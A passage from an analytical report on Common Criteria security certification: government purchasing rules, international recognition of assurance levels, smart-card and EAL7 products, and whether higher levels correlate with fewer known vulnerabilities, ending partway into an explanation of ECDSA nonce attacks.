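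*NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on a National Security Agency (NSA) project, describes the government market of the 1990s as "far too small" to influence successful commercial vendors. The NSA had also tried to add high assurance to ordinary computers with Fortezza, an encryption card, but the card failed on cost, convenience and interoperability.

### "C2 by '92"

In 1987 a national committee on information security issued a policy that required agencies to use class C2 systems for national security information. The evaluation centre changed its objective in the late 1980s and promoted the policy with the slogan "C2 by '92". C2 required log-ins and audit records, but no classification labels, formal model or proof.

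Lipner suggests the centre made the change because so few products had reached the high classes, or because so few had completed evaluation at all. He thinks the problems with mandatory controls were probably also a factor.

Evaluations at the lower classes increased after the policy. Many agencies complied without deliberately choosing an evaluated product, because most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2 and it was hard to buy a commercial one that had not been.

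Vendors gained nothing under this policy by seeking a rating above C2, because an agency that bought a B2 system complied no better than one that bought C2, and it probably paid more. The policy also did little to ensure that products were evaluated in the way agencies used them. In 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to computers with no network connection and with their floppy drives disabled, yet the defence sector was buying more and more copies.

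The evaluation centre settled on C2 after the market for the higher classes had failed to appear. The policy probably kept demand at a low class, but demand had not been higher before it.

### The American rule for national security systems

After the move to the Common Criteria, the United States adopted another purchasing rule, National Security Telecommunications and Information Systems Security Policy (NSTISSP) No. 11. It covered systems that handle classified information, intelligence, military command or weapons. From January 2001, agencies had to give preference to evaluated products for these systems. The rule became mandatory for new purchases on 1 July 2002. *NSTISSP No. 11, Revised Fact Sheet* (2003) lists three ways for a commercial security product to qualify:

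- an evaluation under the international recognition arrangement
- an evaluation under the American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP)
- validation under a separate federal programme for cryptographic modules.

The rule named no assurance level, so an EAL1 certificate satisfied it as well as an EAL7 one. Route Fifty's *Uncle Sam gets tough on rule governing info assurance buys* (2002) quotes its objective that products should "perform as advertised by their respective manufacturers" or satisfy the user's requirements. A vendor that made few claims for its product could therefore comply easily.

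Some contractors feared that even this would create extra work on systems that did not need high security. Mary Ellen Condon of the contractor SRA told Route Fifty that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had ruled out waivers, a decision she thought unreasonable. But according to GAO, the policy as revised in 2003 let agencies defer compliance, case by case, when no evaluated product met their needs or included the latest technology.

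The rule seems to have created much demand for certificates. GAO counted about 20 evaluated products on the American list in January 2002 and 127 in February 2006, with another 142 under evaluation. Ten agencies had also bought evaluated products for systems that the rule did not cover. But the rule gave vendors little reason to seek high assurance levels. On Young's figures, an EAL4 evaluation cost far more than an EAL2 evaluation, and both gave access to the same market. In 2006 most validated American products were below EAL4.

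Protection Profiles could require more than the general rule did. DoD (2003), the Defense Department's instruction on protecting its information systems, made the director of the NSA responsible for writing profiles for the security products the department used. In practice the profiles were mostly modest. Two of the vendors GAO visited had used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which covers "inadvertent or casual attempts" to get past a system's security. This profile carried the old C2 requirements into the Common Criteria, so the "C2 by '92" target outlasted the Orange Book.

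The same instruction required the NSA to approve every cryptographic device that protected classified information. The agencies with the most dangerous opponents therefore relied on NSA approval for their most sensitive equipment, whatever its EAL. This removed some of the most likely customers for EAL6 and EAL7 certificates from the market.

The NSA created demand for a high level in one case. In 2007 it issued a Protection Profile for separation kernels, small operating system cores that keep programs apart, with requirements at roughly EAL6. Green Hills Software had a kernel certified against it in 2008. The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011 because it judged that a conforming kernel did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system. A vendor that had spent years on a second such kernel would have lost its main reason to finish it for the American market.

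### The recognition limit under the CCRA

Recognition under the CCRA means that one member's government treats another member's certificate much like its own. The arrangement signed in 2000 covered EAL1 to EAL4, so if a German certificate was at EAL6, the other members had to accept only the part of the evaluation that EAL4 covered. They could give the rest some weight, but the vendor couldn't count on it.

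A practical reason to stop at EAL4 was that the evaluators' shared handbook then covered only the first four levels, so members had no common method for judging one another's work above that.

The arrangement was valuable to vendors at the levels it covered. GAO reported in 2006 that the arrangement had 22 member countries and that a vendor could sell in all of them after a single evaluation. American agencies could choose from 247 products on the international list, about twice as many as on the American list.

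The members lowered the limit in a new version of the arrangement that took effect on 8 September 2014. They now fully recognise a certificate if the evaluation was at EAL1 or EAL2, or if the product conforms to a collaborative Protection Profile, which an international group of vendors, laboratories and governments writes for a type of product. Flaw remediation can be added in either case. Other members treat a certificate at any higher level as EAL2 unless it follows a collaborative profile. Older certificates kept their recognition up to EAL4, and products already under evaluation and renewals had a three-year transition.

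The members had explained their reasons in a joint statement in 2012. They wanted to raise the general security of commercial products without severely affecting price or how soon the products reached customers. They also wanted laboratories to produce results that other countries could reproduce and compare. A collaborative profile helps because it comes with test instructions for one type of product. At EAL4, evaluators rely more on their own judgement in choosing which parts of the source code to read and which suspicious features to pursue. Another country's certification body cannot easily check those choices from a published report.

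One objection is that EAL2 leaves out attacks that many governments would want a product to withstand. Suppose an expert can find and exploit a flaw in a firewall within a month, using public information, ordinary equipment and unlimited access. This attack scores 10 points, 4 for time and 6 for expertise. The firewall fails at EAL4, which requires resistance to attacks of up to 13 points, but it can pass at EAL2. A foreign government that treats an EAL4 certificate as EAL2 therefore gets no recognised assurance against a single expert working for a month.

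Collaborative profiles do not necessarily fill this gap. The 2014 rules allow them to include assurance requirements up to EAL4, but the profile for network devices, one of the most important, requires roughly EAL1 assurance with detailed tests added. Profiles also take years to write and cover a limited number of product types. If a product has no profile, its certificate is recognised only up to EAL2, however important the product is.

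The members' argument for comparable results is good for common products whose functions are well understood. The objection is stronger for products that protect valuable secrets, because their buyers may care more about the depth of an evaluation than about whether two laboratories would reach the same result. The arrangement allows for this by letting members make their own agreements on higher levels.

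### Why NIAP gave up assurance levels

The United States went further than the CCRA, despite Dale's 2006 plan to concentrate on medium and high assurance. From about 2010, NIAP replaced the levels with its own Protection Profiles, and it now accepts only products that claim exact conformance to an approved profile. The policy that replaced NSTISSP No. 11 in 2013 directs agencies to buy products that meet NIAP's requirements, which makes the profiles part of the purchasing rule.

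NIAP had trouble with the old approach even before the change. GAO reported that NIAP lost about ten of its validators, the reviewers who check the laboratories' work, in fiscal year 2005. Training a replacement took 12 to 24 months. The number of products under evaluation had risen from about 20 in fiscal year 2002 to 142 in February 2006. Deeper evaluations would have needed more expert review from a shrinking staff.

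NIAP also had no way to show that evaluation was worth the money. It had not collected figures on the flaws that laboratories found and vendors fixed, partly because the laboratories had signed non-disclosure agreements with the vendors. Lipner reports that some national schemes had begun to question the process by 2005, and that vulnerability researchers were finding evaluated products resisted attack no better than others.

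According to Lipner, the Common Criteria members eventually concluded that detailed examinations based on design documents brought no benefit. This describes the American position well but not that of all members, since the European schemes still require such documents at EAL4 and above. In early 2014, NIAP announced that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost, and that laboratories would instead run tightly specified tests of particular features.

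Exact conformance also makes certified products easier to compare than the levels did. Under the old approach, one vendor could earn EAL4 for a firewall that claimed to resist careless employees, and another for one that claimed to resist determined outsiders. Under a profile, both firewalls have to address the same threats and pass the same tests. NIAP also expects evaluations to finish within six months. For an agency choosing between two ordinary firewalls, a certificate based on a profile is probably more useful than the level was.

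There are three main objections to the American scheme's reliance on approved profiles. Evaluators who do not examine the source code can miss flaws that tests of external behaviour do not reveal. A vendor that has built its product more carefully than the profile requires cannot show this on an American certificate. A product that fits no approved profile cannot enter the scheme. Before the change, seven of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products had already told GAO that products they needed were missing from the list.

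For more sensitive uses, the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies protect classified data with two independent layers of commercial encryption, so an attacker has to defeat both. This may be good engineering, but the agency relies on combining products for the extra assurance, and vendors still have no reason to seek EAL6 or EAL7.

Because the American and European approaches differ, some vendors pay for certification twice. A German EAL4 certificate does not qualify a product for American national security systems unless the evaluation also followed a profile that NIAP accepts. To serve both groups of buyers, a vendor may need two certificates, such as the ones Fortinet obtained in Canada for FortiOS 6.2.7, one with an assurance level and one without. The Common Criteria's founders had merged the older national criteria to avoid this kind of duplication.

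### Recognition in Europe

European governments had their own, broader agreement, named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security (SOG-IS). It began in 1998 with ITSEC certificates, and the members then extended it to Common Criteria certificates at every level from EAL1 to EAL7, for any kind of product.

The version that took effect in April 2010 was narrower. Members recognised certificates for ordinary products up to EAL4, and higher levels only in two "technical domains". These were smart cards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes, such as payment terminals, which have a casing that detects or resists tampering. A country could issue certificates that the others recognised in a domain only if its certification body had qualified for that domain. The domains have shared guidance on how to carry out and score attacks, so members can compare results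 at high levels, which they can't do for databases, for example.

The EU's certification scheme, EUCC, has applied since February 2025. All member states recognise its certificates, including those at the highest assurance levels. Its two grades, "substantial" and "high", depend on the level of vulnerability analysis and not directly on the EAL. Levels 1 and 2 of the analysis count as substantial, and levels 3 to 5 count as high.

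An unaugmented EAL4 evaluation includes grade 3, so it counts as "high" in the EU, although the standard describes EAL4 as a level that ordinary commercial vendors can reach. EAL7 falls into the same grade. A purchasing rule that asks only for "high" therefore gives a vendor no reason to go past EAL4, much as "C2 by '92" gave vendors no reason to go past C2. (The certificate does state the grade of vulnerability analysis, so a careful buyer can ask for more.)

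Future EU rules could set an even lower minimum. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission can require certificates for a short list of critical products, including smart cards and hardware with security boxes. The lowest grade the act mentions is "substantial", which an EAL2 evaluation satisfies.

The table summarises how governments treat each level when the vendor has added nothing to it.

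| Level | CCRA, 2000 to 2014 | CCRA since 2014, with no collaborative profile | SOG-IS since 2010 | EUCC grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 and EAL2 | In full | In full | In full | Substantial |
| EAL3 | In full | As EAL2 | In full | Substantial |
| EAL4 | In full | As EAL2 | In full | High |
| EAL5 to EAL7 | As EAL4 | As EAL2 | In full in the two technical domains; otherwise as EAL4 | High |

### Whether the limits caused the clustering

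The EAL4 recognition limit in this table could explain why vendors stopped at that level, but only if enough governments wanted a higher one. Suppose reaching EAL5 costs a firewall maker an extra $1 million, and ten governments would each bring in $200,000 of additional profit if the firewall had that level. With full recognition, one evaluation earns $2 million and is worth the cost. If only the government that issued the certificate counts the higher level, the vendor earns $200,000 and loses money. If only two governments care about EAL5, the vendor can earn at most $400,000, so the evaluation is a bad investment with or without recognition.

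Most of the evidence suggests that general-purpose products were in the second situation. Before any recognition arrangement existed, 79% of Orange Book evaluations were at C2 or B1. Honeywell and Digital gave up on A1 because they expected too few sales, although export controls made Digital's market smaller. The Caernarvon partners were building a smart card, which could receive European recognition at high levels, but they still found no government that asked for EAL7.

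The American figures for 2006 also suggest that the CCRA's limit was not what held most vendors back. Seven in ten were below EAL4, the highest level that other countries recognised. Many more should have been at EAL4 if they had wanted higher levels and the limit had stopped them.

The number of products drops sharply just above the limit, from 44 at EAL4 to two at EAL5. Recognition may explain part of the drop, but two other things also changed above EAL4. The standard describes EAL4 as the highest level that vendors can feasibly add to an existing product, and in the United States the NSA did any testing beyond it. These figures alone cannot show how much each of the three contributed.

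If recognition were the main reason for seeking EAL4, the level should have almost disappeared from ordinary products after 2014, when the members lowered the recognition limit without changing the cost of EAL4. In the five product categories from the June 2024 list, 29 of the 79 products that had a level were at EAL4, or 37%, compared with 29% in the 2006 American list. The two lists cover different countries and kinds of product, so the increase means little, but there is no sign of a collapse. Vendors were presumably still seeking EAL4 for European buyers, who recognised it under SOG-IS.

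The period before 2010, when SOG-IS members recognised all seven levels for every kind of product, may be the most informative case. A French or German firewall maker could have had an EAL5 or EAL6 certificate accepted by the other participating governments, but few vendors outside smart cards took advantage of this. IBM's software for dividing a mainframe into separate partitions, which the German scheme certified at EAL5, was one of the exceptions. When the members narrowed the agreement in 2010, they kept high-level recognition mainly for the kind of product whose vendors were already using it.

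So the limits on recognition mostly followed the clustering. They probably made it harder to reverse, because a vendor considering EAL5 for an ordinary product could count on fewer buyers. American purchasing policy affected the other large group in the record, the products with no level, much more directly, because NIAP stopped assigning levels.

The EUCC could give Europe a limit that does cause clustering. Under the old national schemes, a vendor could have any product evaluated at a high level, though other countries might not recognise the result. Under the EUCC, certification bodies can use grades 4 and 5 of the vulnerability analysis only for products in the two technical domains or for types of product with a suitable Protection Profile on the scheme's list. Any other product needs a justified exception. The genuscreen firewall has a German certificate from 2023 that includes grade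 4. Unless a listed profile covers the firewall, its maker would now need an exception to have the next version evaluated at that grade.

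## Where high levels became normal

Smart cards are the only large group of products that routinely reach EAL5 and EAL6. A few data diodes, one operating system, some card software and a few separation kernels reached high levels by other routes.

### What card issuers ask for

Banks and passport offices issue security chips to people they do not trust. A thief, or the cardholder, can take the card to a laboratory and measure how much power the chip draws while it uses a secret key, or fire a laser at it until it makes an error they can exploit. A firewall vendor can assume a locked room and honest administrators, but a card issuer cannot, and replacing millions of cards is slow and expensive. Card issuers therefore have good reason to pay for attack testing, and they order enough cards that they can require it of manufacturers.

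Electronic signature law is an explicit source of demand for high assurance. In the EU, a "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but the signer must use a certified device. A 2016 European Commission decision named the Common Criteria and a set of European Protection Profiles as the standard for devices that signers keep themselves, such as cards. Those profiles require EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade of vulnerability analysis.

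Passport issuers rely on profiles too, and these set different grades for different functions. Basic Access Control, the older way of unlocking a passport chip, derives its key from details printed on the passport, which an attacker may be able to guess. Its profile requires only the vulnerability analysis that comes with EAL4. The profile for Extended Access Control, which protects fingerprints, requires AVA_VAN.5. This difference explains why sec-certs lists IN Smart Identity's certificates of May and June 2026 at EAL4+ for Basic Access Control and at EAL5+ for Extended Access Control or signatures.

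Banks have a less direct influence. EMVCo, which the payment networks jointly own, approves chips through its own security evaluation and does not require an EAL. That evaluation covers much the same attacks as a Common Criteria one, so a chip maker that sells to both banks and governments can reuse much of its work.

Chip makers have a profile as well, which Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and others wrote and the German scheme certified in 2014. It requires EAL4 plus two additions, AVA_VAN.5 and ALC_DVS.2, which requires a justification that security at the development sites is sufficient. These two additions explain most of the plus signs on card certificates. Thales's MultiApp v4 card platform, for example, was listed at EAL5+ in December 2025 with exactly those two. EAL6 already includes both, so the plus sign on a Samsung chip that the French scheme certified at EAL6+ in 2019 refers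 to a fuller summary in the Security Target.

A chip at EAL4+ under this profile therefore faces the same class of attacker as one at EAL6+. The higher level mainly adds evidence about the design and code. Card evaluators also use a more demanding scoring scale than the default one for products such as software, according to a certification report from ANSSI (2026), France's cybersecurity agency.

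The profiles explain why almost no smart card is below EAL4+, but not why so many are above it. One reason is probably that EAL5 or EAL6 adds less cost once a maker has paid for the hardest attack testing and for secure sites. Governments across Europe also recognise these higher levels for cards. Another reason is that other companies build on the chip's certificate.

### How a card reuses its chip's certificate

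A finished passport has at least three layers, often from different companies: the chip, an operating system or "platform", and an application that holds the passport data. Under composite evaluation, a laboratory evaluates each layer on top of the certified layer below it.

The chip's laboratory prepares a version of its technical report to share with the next laboratory. This report covers the attacks the laboratory tried and the precautions that software on the chip must take. For instance, the software might have to check a PIN twice, so that one well-timed laser pulse cannot skip the check. The platform's laboratory confirms that the software takes these precautions and then attacks the combined product, without going through the chip's design again. The application's laboratory later does the same with the platform.

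IN Smart Identity's certificates show the chain from chip to platform to application. In March 2020, ANSSI certified the ID-One Cosmo V9.1 platform on an Infineon chip (ANSSI, 2020). In May 2026, at least four of the company's new certificates were for applications on that platform, and five more were for applications on its successor, V9.2.

Suppose it costs $1 million to evaluate a chip, $500,000 to evaluate a platform and $200,000 to evaluate an application. The chip supports five platforms, and each platform supports four applications. Composite evaluation would cost $1 million + $2.5 million + $4 million, or $7.5 million. Fully evaluating all three layers for each of the 20 finished cards would cost 20 × $1.7 million, or $34 million.

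Composite evaluation also pushes chips toward higher levels. Under the European rules, a card generally can't claim an assurance requirement that its chip has not met, so a platform maker that wants EAL5+ can't use a chip at EAL4+. A chip maker therefore has to satisfy its most demanding customer, even if most passport offices would accept less.

Reuse carries a risk, because a flaw in a certified chip can affect every card built on it. Old results also become less reliable as attackers improve. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2026), recommends reassessing a product regularly, for example every year, when other evaluations depend on its certificate.

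### The products certified at EAL7

The table lists the EAL7 products that can be identified by name from certificates, certification reports and public lists.

| Product | Type | Scheme | Certified | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenix Interactive Link 2.1 | Data diode | United States | August 2005 | EAL7 |
| Fox-IT Fort Fox FFHDD2+ | Data diode | Netherlands | June 2010 | EAL7+ |
| ProvenCore 1.0 | Operating system | France | May 2019 | EAL7 |
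| Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE v1.00 | Data diode | Germany | April 2021, February 2026 | EAL7+ |
| Thales MultiApp V5.0 virtual machine | Smart-card software | France | October 2022, February 2026 | EAL7 |
| Fox-IT data diode | Data diode | Netherlands | 2023 | EAL7+ |
| Thales MultiApp V5.1 virtual machine | Smart-card software | France | November 2023, February 2026 | EAL7 |

The levels for the two Thales products in 2022 and 2023 are inferred, but they match the Common Criteria Portal, which shows one French EAL7 certificate for each of those years. The portal also shows a French one from 2020, and jtsec counts a Dutch one from 2024, but neither source's count names the product. That brings the total to at least twelve certificates in twenty-one years, for fewer than ten products.

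Dale's table of August 2006 seems to have left out the Tenix diode. The table has nothing above EAL5, yet sec-certs lists the diode at EAL7 under the American scheme from 30 August 2005. The American total at EAL5 or above was therefore at least three products, not two.

### What the boundary contained

Arbit's diode is a small plug-in module with a photodiode inside. Light from the sending network arrives at the input port, and the photodiode turns it into an electrical signal at the output port. According to BSI, the device has no logic, no settings, no return values and no error messages. Its one security function is to prevent information that enters at the output from leaving at the input.

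The customer is responsible for everything else. The customer must protect the module from unauthorised physical influence, including optical and electrical influence and radiation. Trained integrators must install it so that signals don't leak, and the power supply must stay within 5 percent of 3.3 volts. The servers that send and receive the files are not part of the product. Arbit delivers the module and a paper installation guide in person, with two people involved.

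The laboratory, TÜV Informationstechnik, found the module resistant to attackers with high attack potential, but only in that environment. The claim does not cover an attacker who can get at the power supply.

Other diode vendors made different assumptions. The Tenix Security Target is 42 pages long and lists seven assumptions, including ones about emissions, staff and training. Fox-IT's 2010 Security Target is 18 pages long and lists two, one about the network and one about physical protection, according to sec-certs.

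ProvenCore is much harder to prove anything about. *Securing the “Secure World”*, by its vendor ProvenRun, describes it as the small operating system that runs the protected half of an Arm processor. The other half runs an ordinary system such as Android or Linux. That system cannot reach into the protected half, so its millions of lines of code do not need proofs. ProvenRun claims that it proved ProvenCore's entire trusted computing base, including process management, down to the generated code, which would go further than EAL7 requires.

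ANSSI (2019) lists ProvenCore 1.0 at EAL7, but the one-page certificate does not describe the boundary of the certified product, so the vendor's statements are the only evidence of how much the proofs cover. The certified product was presumably the operating system alone, without the applications that a phone or car maker would add.

ProvenRun has not repeated its EAL7 certification. The company reports that ProvenCore passed an EAL5+ evaluation on a different type of processor in 2022, and that it did not ask ANSSI for a certificate. Its pending evaluations are also at EAL5+, and cover ProvenCore on the company's own hardware and allow for added applications. By July 2025, the portal had no valid EAL7 certificate from 2019, so the original had evidently expired. If customers had been asking for EAL7, the company would probably have renewed the certificate.

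Thales's MultiApp V5.1 card platform is certified at EAL6+ as a whole, and the EAL7 evaluation covers only its interpreter. The interpreter carries out an application's instructions one by one, and it is where the card can stop one application from reading another's data. ANSSI also allows customers to load new applications without affecting the certificate, if those applications follow the platform's development rules.

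### A separation kernel for high robustness

A separation kernel divides one computer into partitions that behave like separate machines, connected only by channels the system's builder has allowed. A fighter aircraft, for example, could process secret and unclassified data on one processor instead of carrying two.

The NSA's 2007 profile for these kernels targeted "high robustness", the Defense Department's term for protecting very valuable information against capable attackers. It took most of its requirements from EAL6, added some from EAL7, and included penetration testing by the NSA.

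Green Hills Software had built INTEGRITY-178B for avionics, where regulators already required thorough documentation and tests of every branch of the code, so much of the evidence existed before the security evaluation began. An engineer at Rockwell Collins, an avionics company, modelled the kernel in the ACL2 theorem prover and proved a separation property. This means, roughly, that after any step, the contents of a block of memory depend only on the blocks that the policy allows to influence it. The 2008 certificate covered the kernel on one PowerPC processor board.

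In 2011 the NSA withdrew the profile, arguing that the kernel alone did not secure the larger system. The objection is reasonable, because a kernel can enforce its table of allowed channels perfectly even if an integrator has put a wrong entry in the table or loaded a program into the wrong partition. The certificate also would not have covered a different processor board.

But the objection applies to every certified component, including smart-card chips and data diodes. Card buyers dealt with it by requiring a certificate for each layer and checking how the layers fit together. The NSA could have tried something similar for aircraft computers, but it stopped asking for the kernel certificate.

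European schemes still certify separation kernels, but at lower levels. sec-certs lists a 2022 certificate for SYSGO's PikeOS at EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5. BSI certified Kernkonzept's L4Re at EAL4+ in 2025, with flaw remediation as the only addition.

### Vendors' claims to be first or highest

Vendors of rare certificates advertise them, and the claims need checking.

ProvenRun describes ProvenCore as "the world's first to achieve Common Criteria EAL7 certification". It was not the first product to do so, since the Tenix diode was certified fourteen years earlier and the Fox-IT diode nine. The company's original announcement made the narrower claim that it was the first operating system, and nothing on the lists contradicts this. The announcement also calls ProvenCore the first operating system proven down to the generated code. This is doubtful, because seL4 researchers published a proof in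 2013 linking that kernel's compiled binary to its C code. ProvenRun may mean that its proof covers more of the system.

Arbit called its diode one of only two products in the world certified at EAL7+. The portal's July 2025 table lists two valid certificates with that label, one German and one Dutch, but also three at plain EAL7. The plus on Arbit's certificate stands for ALC_FLR.1, the most basic grade of flaw remediation, which does not make the product harder to attack. Arbit later described EAL7+ as the highest certification level worldwide, which is true only in the sense that no level is above EAL7. Its claim to have the first EAL7+ certificate under the German scheme fits the portal's figures.

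Gemalto announced in 2007 that its Java Card software had reached the "highest level of certification". The certificate was at EAL4, with formal components from EAL7. The software is probably the virtual machine that Beckert and colleagues describe. Thales bought Gemalto in 2019, and the virtual machines in the table come from the same business. That business therefore probably took about fifteen years to get from the formal evidence to full EAL7.

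### Which conditions mattered

All of the EAL7 products have a small boundary and few functions, but those traits alone don't get a product to EAL7. Common Criteria lists three data diodes from 2021 at very different levels: ADPICS at EAL1 in Singapore, Sphyrna at EAL4+ in Canada, and Arbit at EAL7+ in Germany. L4Re, a small kernel with a narrow purpose, reached only EAL4+.

Added functions seem to lower the assurance level. On 15 May 2026 the Dutch scheme certified two versions of NXP's JCOP 8.9 card software on the same chip. sec-certs lists the basic version at EAL5 and the version with a phone-SIM extension at EAL4. Different buyers' profiles may explain some of this gap, so it is weak evidence about how hard the higher level is to reach.

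A stable design does a lot to keep evaluation costs down. Arbit's diode was version 1.00 in both 2021 and 2026, and the laboratory reused results from the first evaluation. Only the part inside the EAL7 boundary has to stay stable, however, and a vendor can choose that part with future patches in mind. Thales's 2026 certificate for MultiApp V5.1 covers four configurations, two of them with patched biometric functions. The patches concerned functions other than the interpreter, so they would have disturbed little of the EAL7 evidence.

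The best explanation for certification at EAL4+ to EAL6 is a buyer who insists on the level. Smart cards have such buyers, and high levels are routine for these cards. Separation kernels had one in the United States from 2007 to 2011, and a kernel was certified at roughly EAL6 within about a year of the publication of a protection profile for them. No American kernel profile at that level has replaced it.

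High stakes alone do not raise assurance levels the way a buyer's rule does. Saab's TactiGuard PG filters data passing between systems with different classification levels, much the same setting as a data diode, and its description in sec-certs' *TactiGuard PG* calls for "high assurance". It was certified in June 2026 at EAL4+, with the vulnerability analysis that EAL4 normally includes. A content filter is far more complicated than a photodiode because it has to parse the files it passes, but nobody seems to have required a higher level either.

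The EAL7 products are an exception to the rule about buyers. Neither Arbit's 2026 certificate nor Thales's claims conformance to a Protection Profile, so no group of buyers had made EAL7 a requirement in that way. Recognition gave Arbit no incentive either, since no other government has to recognise its certificate above EAL4. These vendors seem to have sought EAL7 to distinguish themselves, perhaps with encouragement from individual defence or government customers that was not made public. That is a weaker motive than a purchasing rule, which would explain why so few vendors have sought the level.

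Most of the successful vendors could also produce their evidence with little extra work. Green Hills already had its avionics records, Thales had years of formal models, and Arbit's device had almost nothing to document. The Caernarvon partners had to create their evidence from scratch and did not finish.

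## Whether a higher level meant a more secure product

Card issuers who insisted on EAL5 or EAL6 got chips that evaluators had examined closely. It is harder to establish whether products at higher levels also had fewer or less serious flaws.

### Certificates matched with known vulnerabilities

The best measurement comes from *sec-certs* (2023), by Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, who built the database of the same name. They collected 5,356 certificates from the Common Criteria portal, of which 1,631 were valid and the rest archived. They looked for each product in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of known flaws, which lists the products each flaw affects and gives most flaws a severity score of up to 10.

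A program matched certificates to vulnerabilities, requiring identical vendors, the same main version numbers, and similar product names. Two of the researchers checked the matches for 100 certificates by hand and judged 89% of them correct. The program linked 362 certificates to at least one vulnerability and found 3,114 vulnerabilities in all. These counts are probably too low, because the team set the program to avoid false matches, which made it miss some true ones.

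The team left smart cards out of the analysis that followed because card makers rarely report flaws to the American catalogue, and the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the category, across 23 certificates.

For the remaining products, the team used Spearman's rank correlation to compare assurance grades with vulnerabilities published while each certificate was valid. The correlation runs from −1 to 1. A value of −1 would mean that products with higher grades always ranked lower for vulnerabilities, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

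| Grade | Number of vulnerabilities | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Version control (ALC_CMC) | −0.08 | −0.35 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

Products at higher levels therefore had about as many flaws as those at lower levels, but the flaws were less severe on average. Janovsky and colleagues call the correlations with severity strong, which overstates them. Squaring −0.28 gives about 0.08, so the EAL accounts for roughly 8% of the variation in the severity ranking.

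The two columns also come from very different samples. The team compared EALs with the number of vulnerabilities for 2,927 certificates, most of which had none. Average severity can be calculated only for products with at least one vulnerability, and the reported p-value implies a sample of about 190.

### Why the correlation does not show cause

Leaving out smart cards removed most of the certificates at EAL5 and EAL6. None of the ordinary security products on the June 2024 list was at either level. The −0.28 therefore mostly reflects differences among EAL1 to EAL4, and the study provides almost no evidence on whether the high levels are worth their cost.

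Vendors also choose their own levels. A company with experienced security engineers may aim for EAL4 because it can pass easily, and its products would have had milder flaws anyway. The table gives some support to this explanation, since version control is linked to severity as strongly as vulnerability analysis is. Good version control does not make a flaw less dangerous, but it is a sign of a well-run company.

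The type of product also affects the scores. A flaw that strangers can exploit over the internet gets a higher score than one that requires a log-in at the machine. If vendors of internet-facing products tend to choose lower levels, higher levels would correlate with lower scores even if evaluation had no effect.

The study also counts flaws in parts of a product outside the evaluation boundary. A severe flaw in a firewall's unevaluated reporting tool, for example, counts against the firewall's EAL. This probably makes evaluation look less effective than it is.

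Reporting bias is the hardest problem, because the catalogue contains only flaws that somebody looked for, found and reported. Suppose two firewalls each have 20 flaws, and researchers find ten in the one that sells millions but only two in the one that a few ministries use. The second firewall would look safer in the catalogue, though the two are equally insecure.

Uneven attention from researchers can also distort average severity. A product with one known flaw that scores 9 has an average of 9. If researchers study it more closely and find four more flaws that each score 5, the average drops to 5.8, although the product is no safer. If products at higher levels attract more study, this alone could produce a negative correlation between level and average severity.

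Products with higher grades for flaw remediation had slightly more known vulnerabilities. This may reflect reporting bias, since vendors with good procedures for handling flaws probably publish more of them. The team tested only for negative correlations, so it did not count this one. Its p-value was 0.994, but a test for a positive correlation would have given 0.006, below the team's threshold of 0.01.

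Comparisons of the kinds of flaw found are less affected by these problems. The most common weaknesses in certified products were buffer overflows, poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information. The eight most common weaknesses in a separate sample of open-source projects were all among the 15 most common in certified products. Evaluation does not seem to have eliminated any common type of mistake.

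### ROCA

For chips at the high levels, the public evidence is mainly a few successful attacks. These show what a laboratory can miss at EAL5 or EAL6, but not how often evaluation fails, since people hear about them because they succeeded.

The best known is ROCA, a flaw in a software library that Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied with its security chips. The library generated keys for RSA, an encryption and signature method. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can work out the private key. The library chose primes with a particular structure, which made recovering them practical.

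*Public disclosure*, by CRoCS, the Masaryk University centre that found the flaw with two partners, put the cost of breaking a 1024-bit key at $40 to $80 of rented computing, and a 2048-bit key at $20,000 to $40,000. The attacker needed only the public key, not physical access to the card. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, 2017) estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

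According to CRoCS, the flaw had been present in devices certified at EAL5+ since at least 2012. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out* (2017), a post from the security company RSA, lists the card chip with its firmware at EAL5+ and Infineon's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores a computer's keys and helps check its software at start-up, at EAL4+.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed ROCA, because the keys worked and the random number generator was sound. The structure of the primes showed up only in the statistics of many keys, which the discoverers had exported from various cards for earlier research. They did not need to take apart a chip or its software.

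Laboratories had the access they needed, since they could have generated the same keys. Patel notes that the evaluators' handbook can prescribe a process of searching, forming hypotheses and testing them, but has no step that finds an unknown flaw. Presumably nobody formed the right hypothesis. The claims certified for the chips included resistance to attackers with high attack potential, so the flaw was well within the evaluation's intended scope.

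Other companies had built cards on these chips and reused their certificates, so the flaw spread widely. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to ROCA and found 119 more that refer to those 16. In June 2017 an Austrian health-sector provider warned EU governments, naming two affected card products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's government learned only in early September, shortly before municipal elections with online voting, that its identity cards used a vulnerable chip.

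### TPM-Fail and Minerva

TPM-Fail, Minerva and EUCLEAK all concern the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). For each signature, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and computes

s = (h + r × d) / k

where d is the private key, h is a digest of the message, and r is a number that depends on k. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed public number N. The signature consists of r and s, so an attacker who knows the message lacks only k and d. Anyone who learns k can rearrange the formula:

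d = (s × k − h) / r

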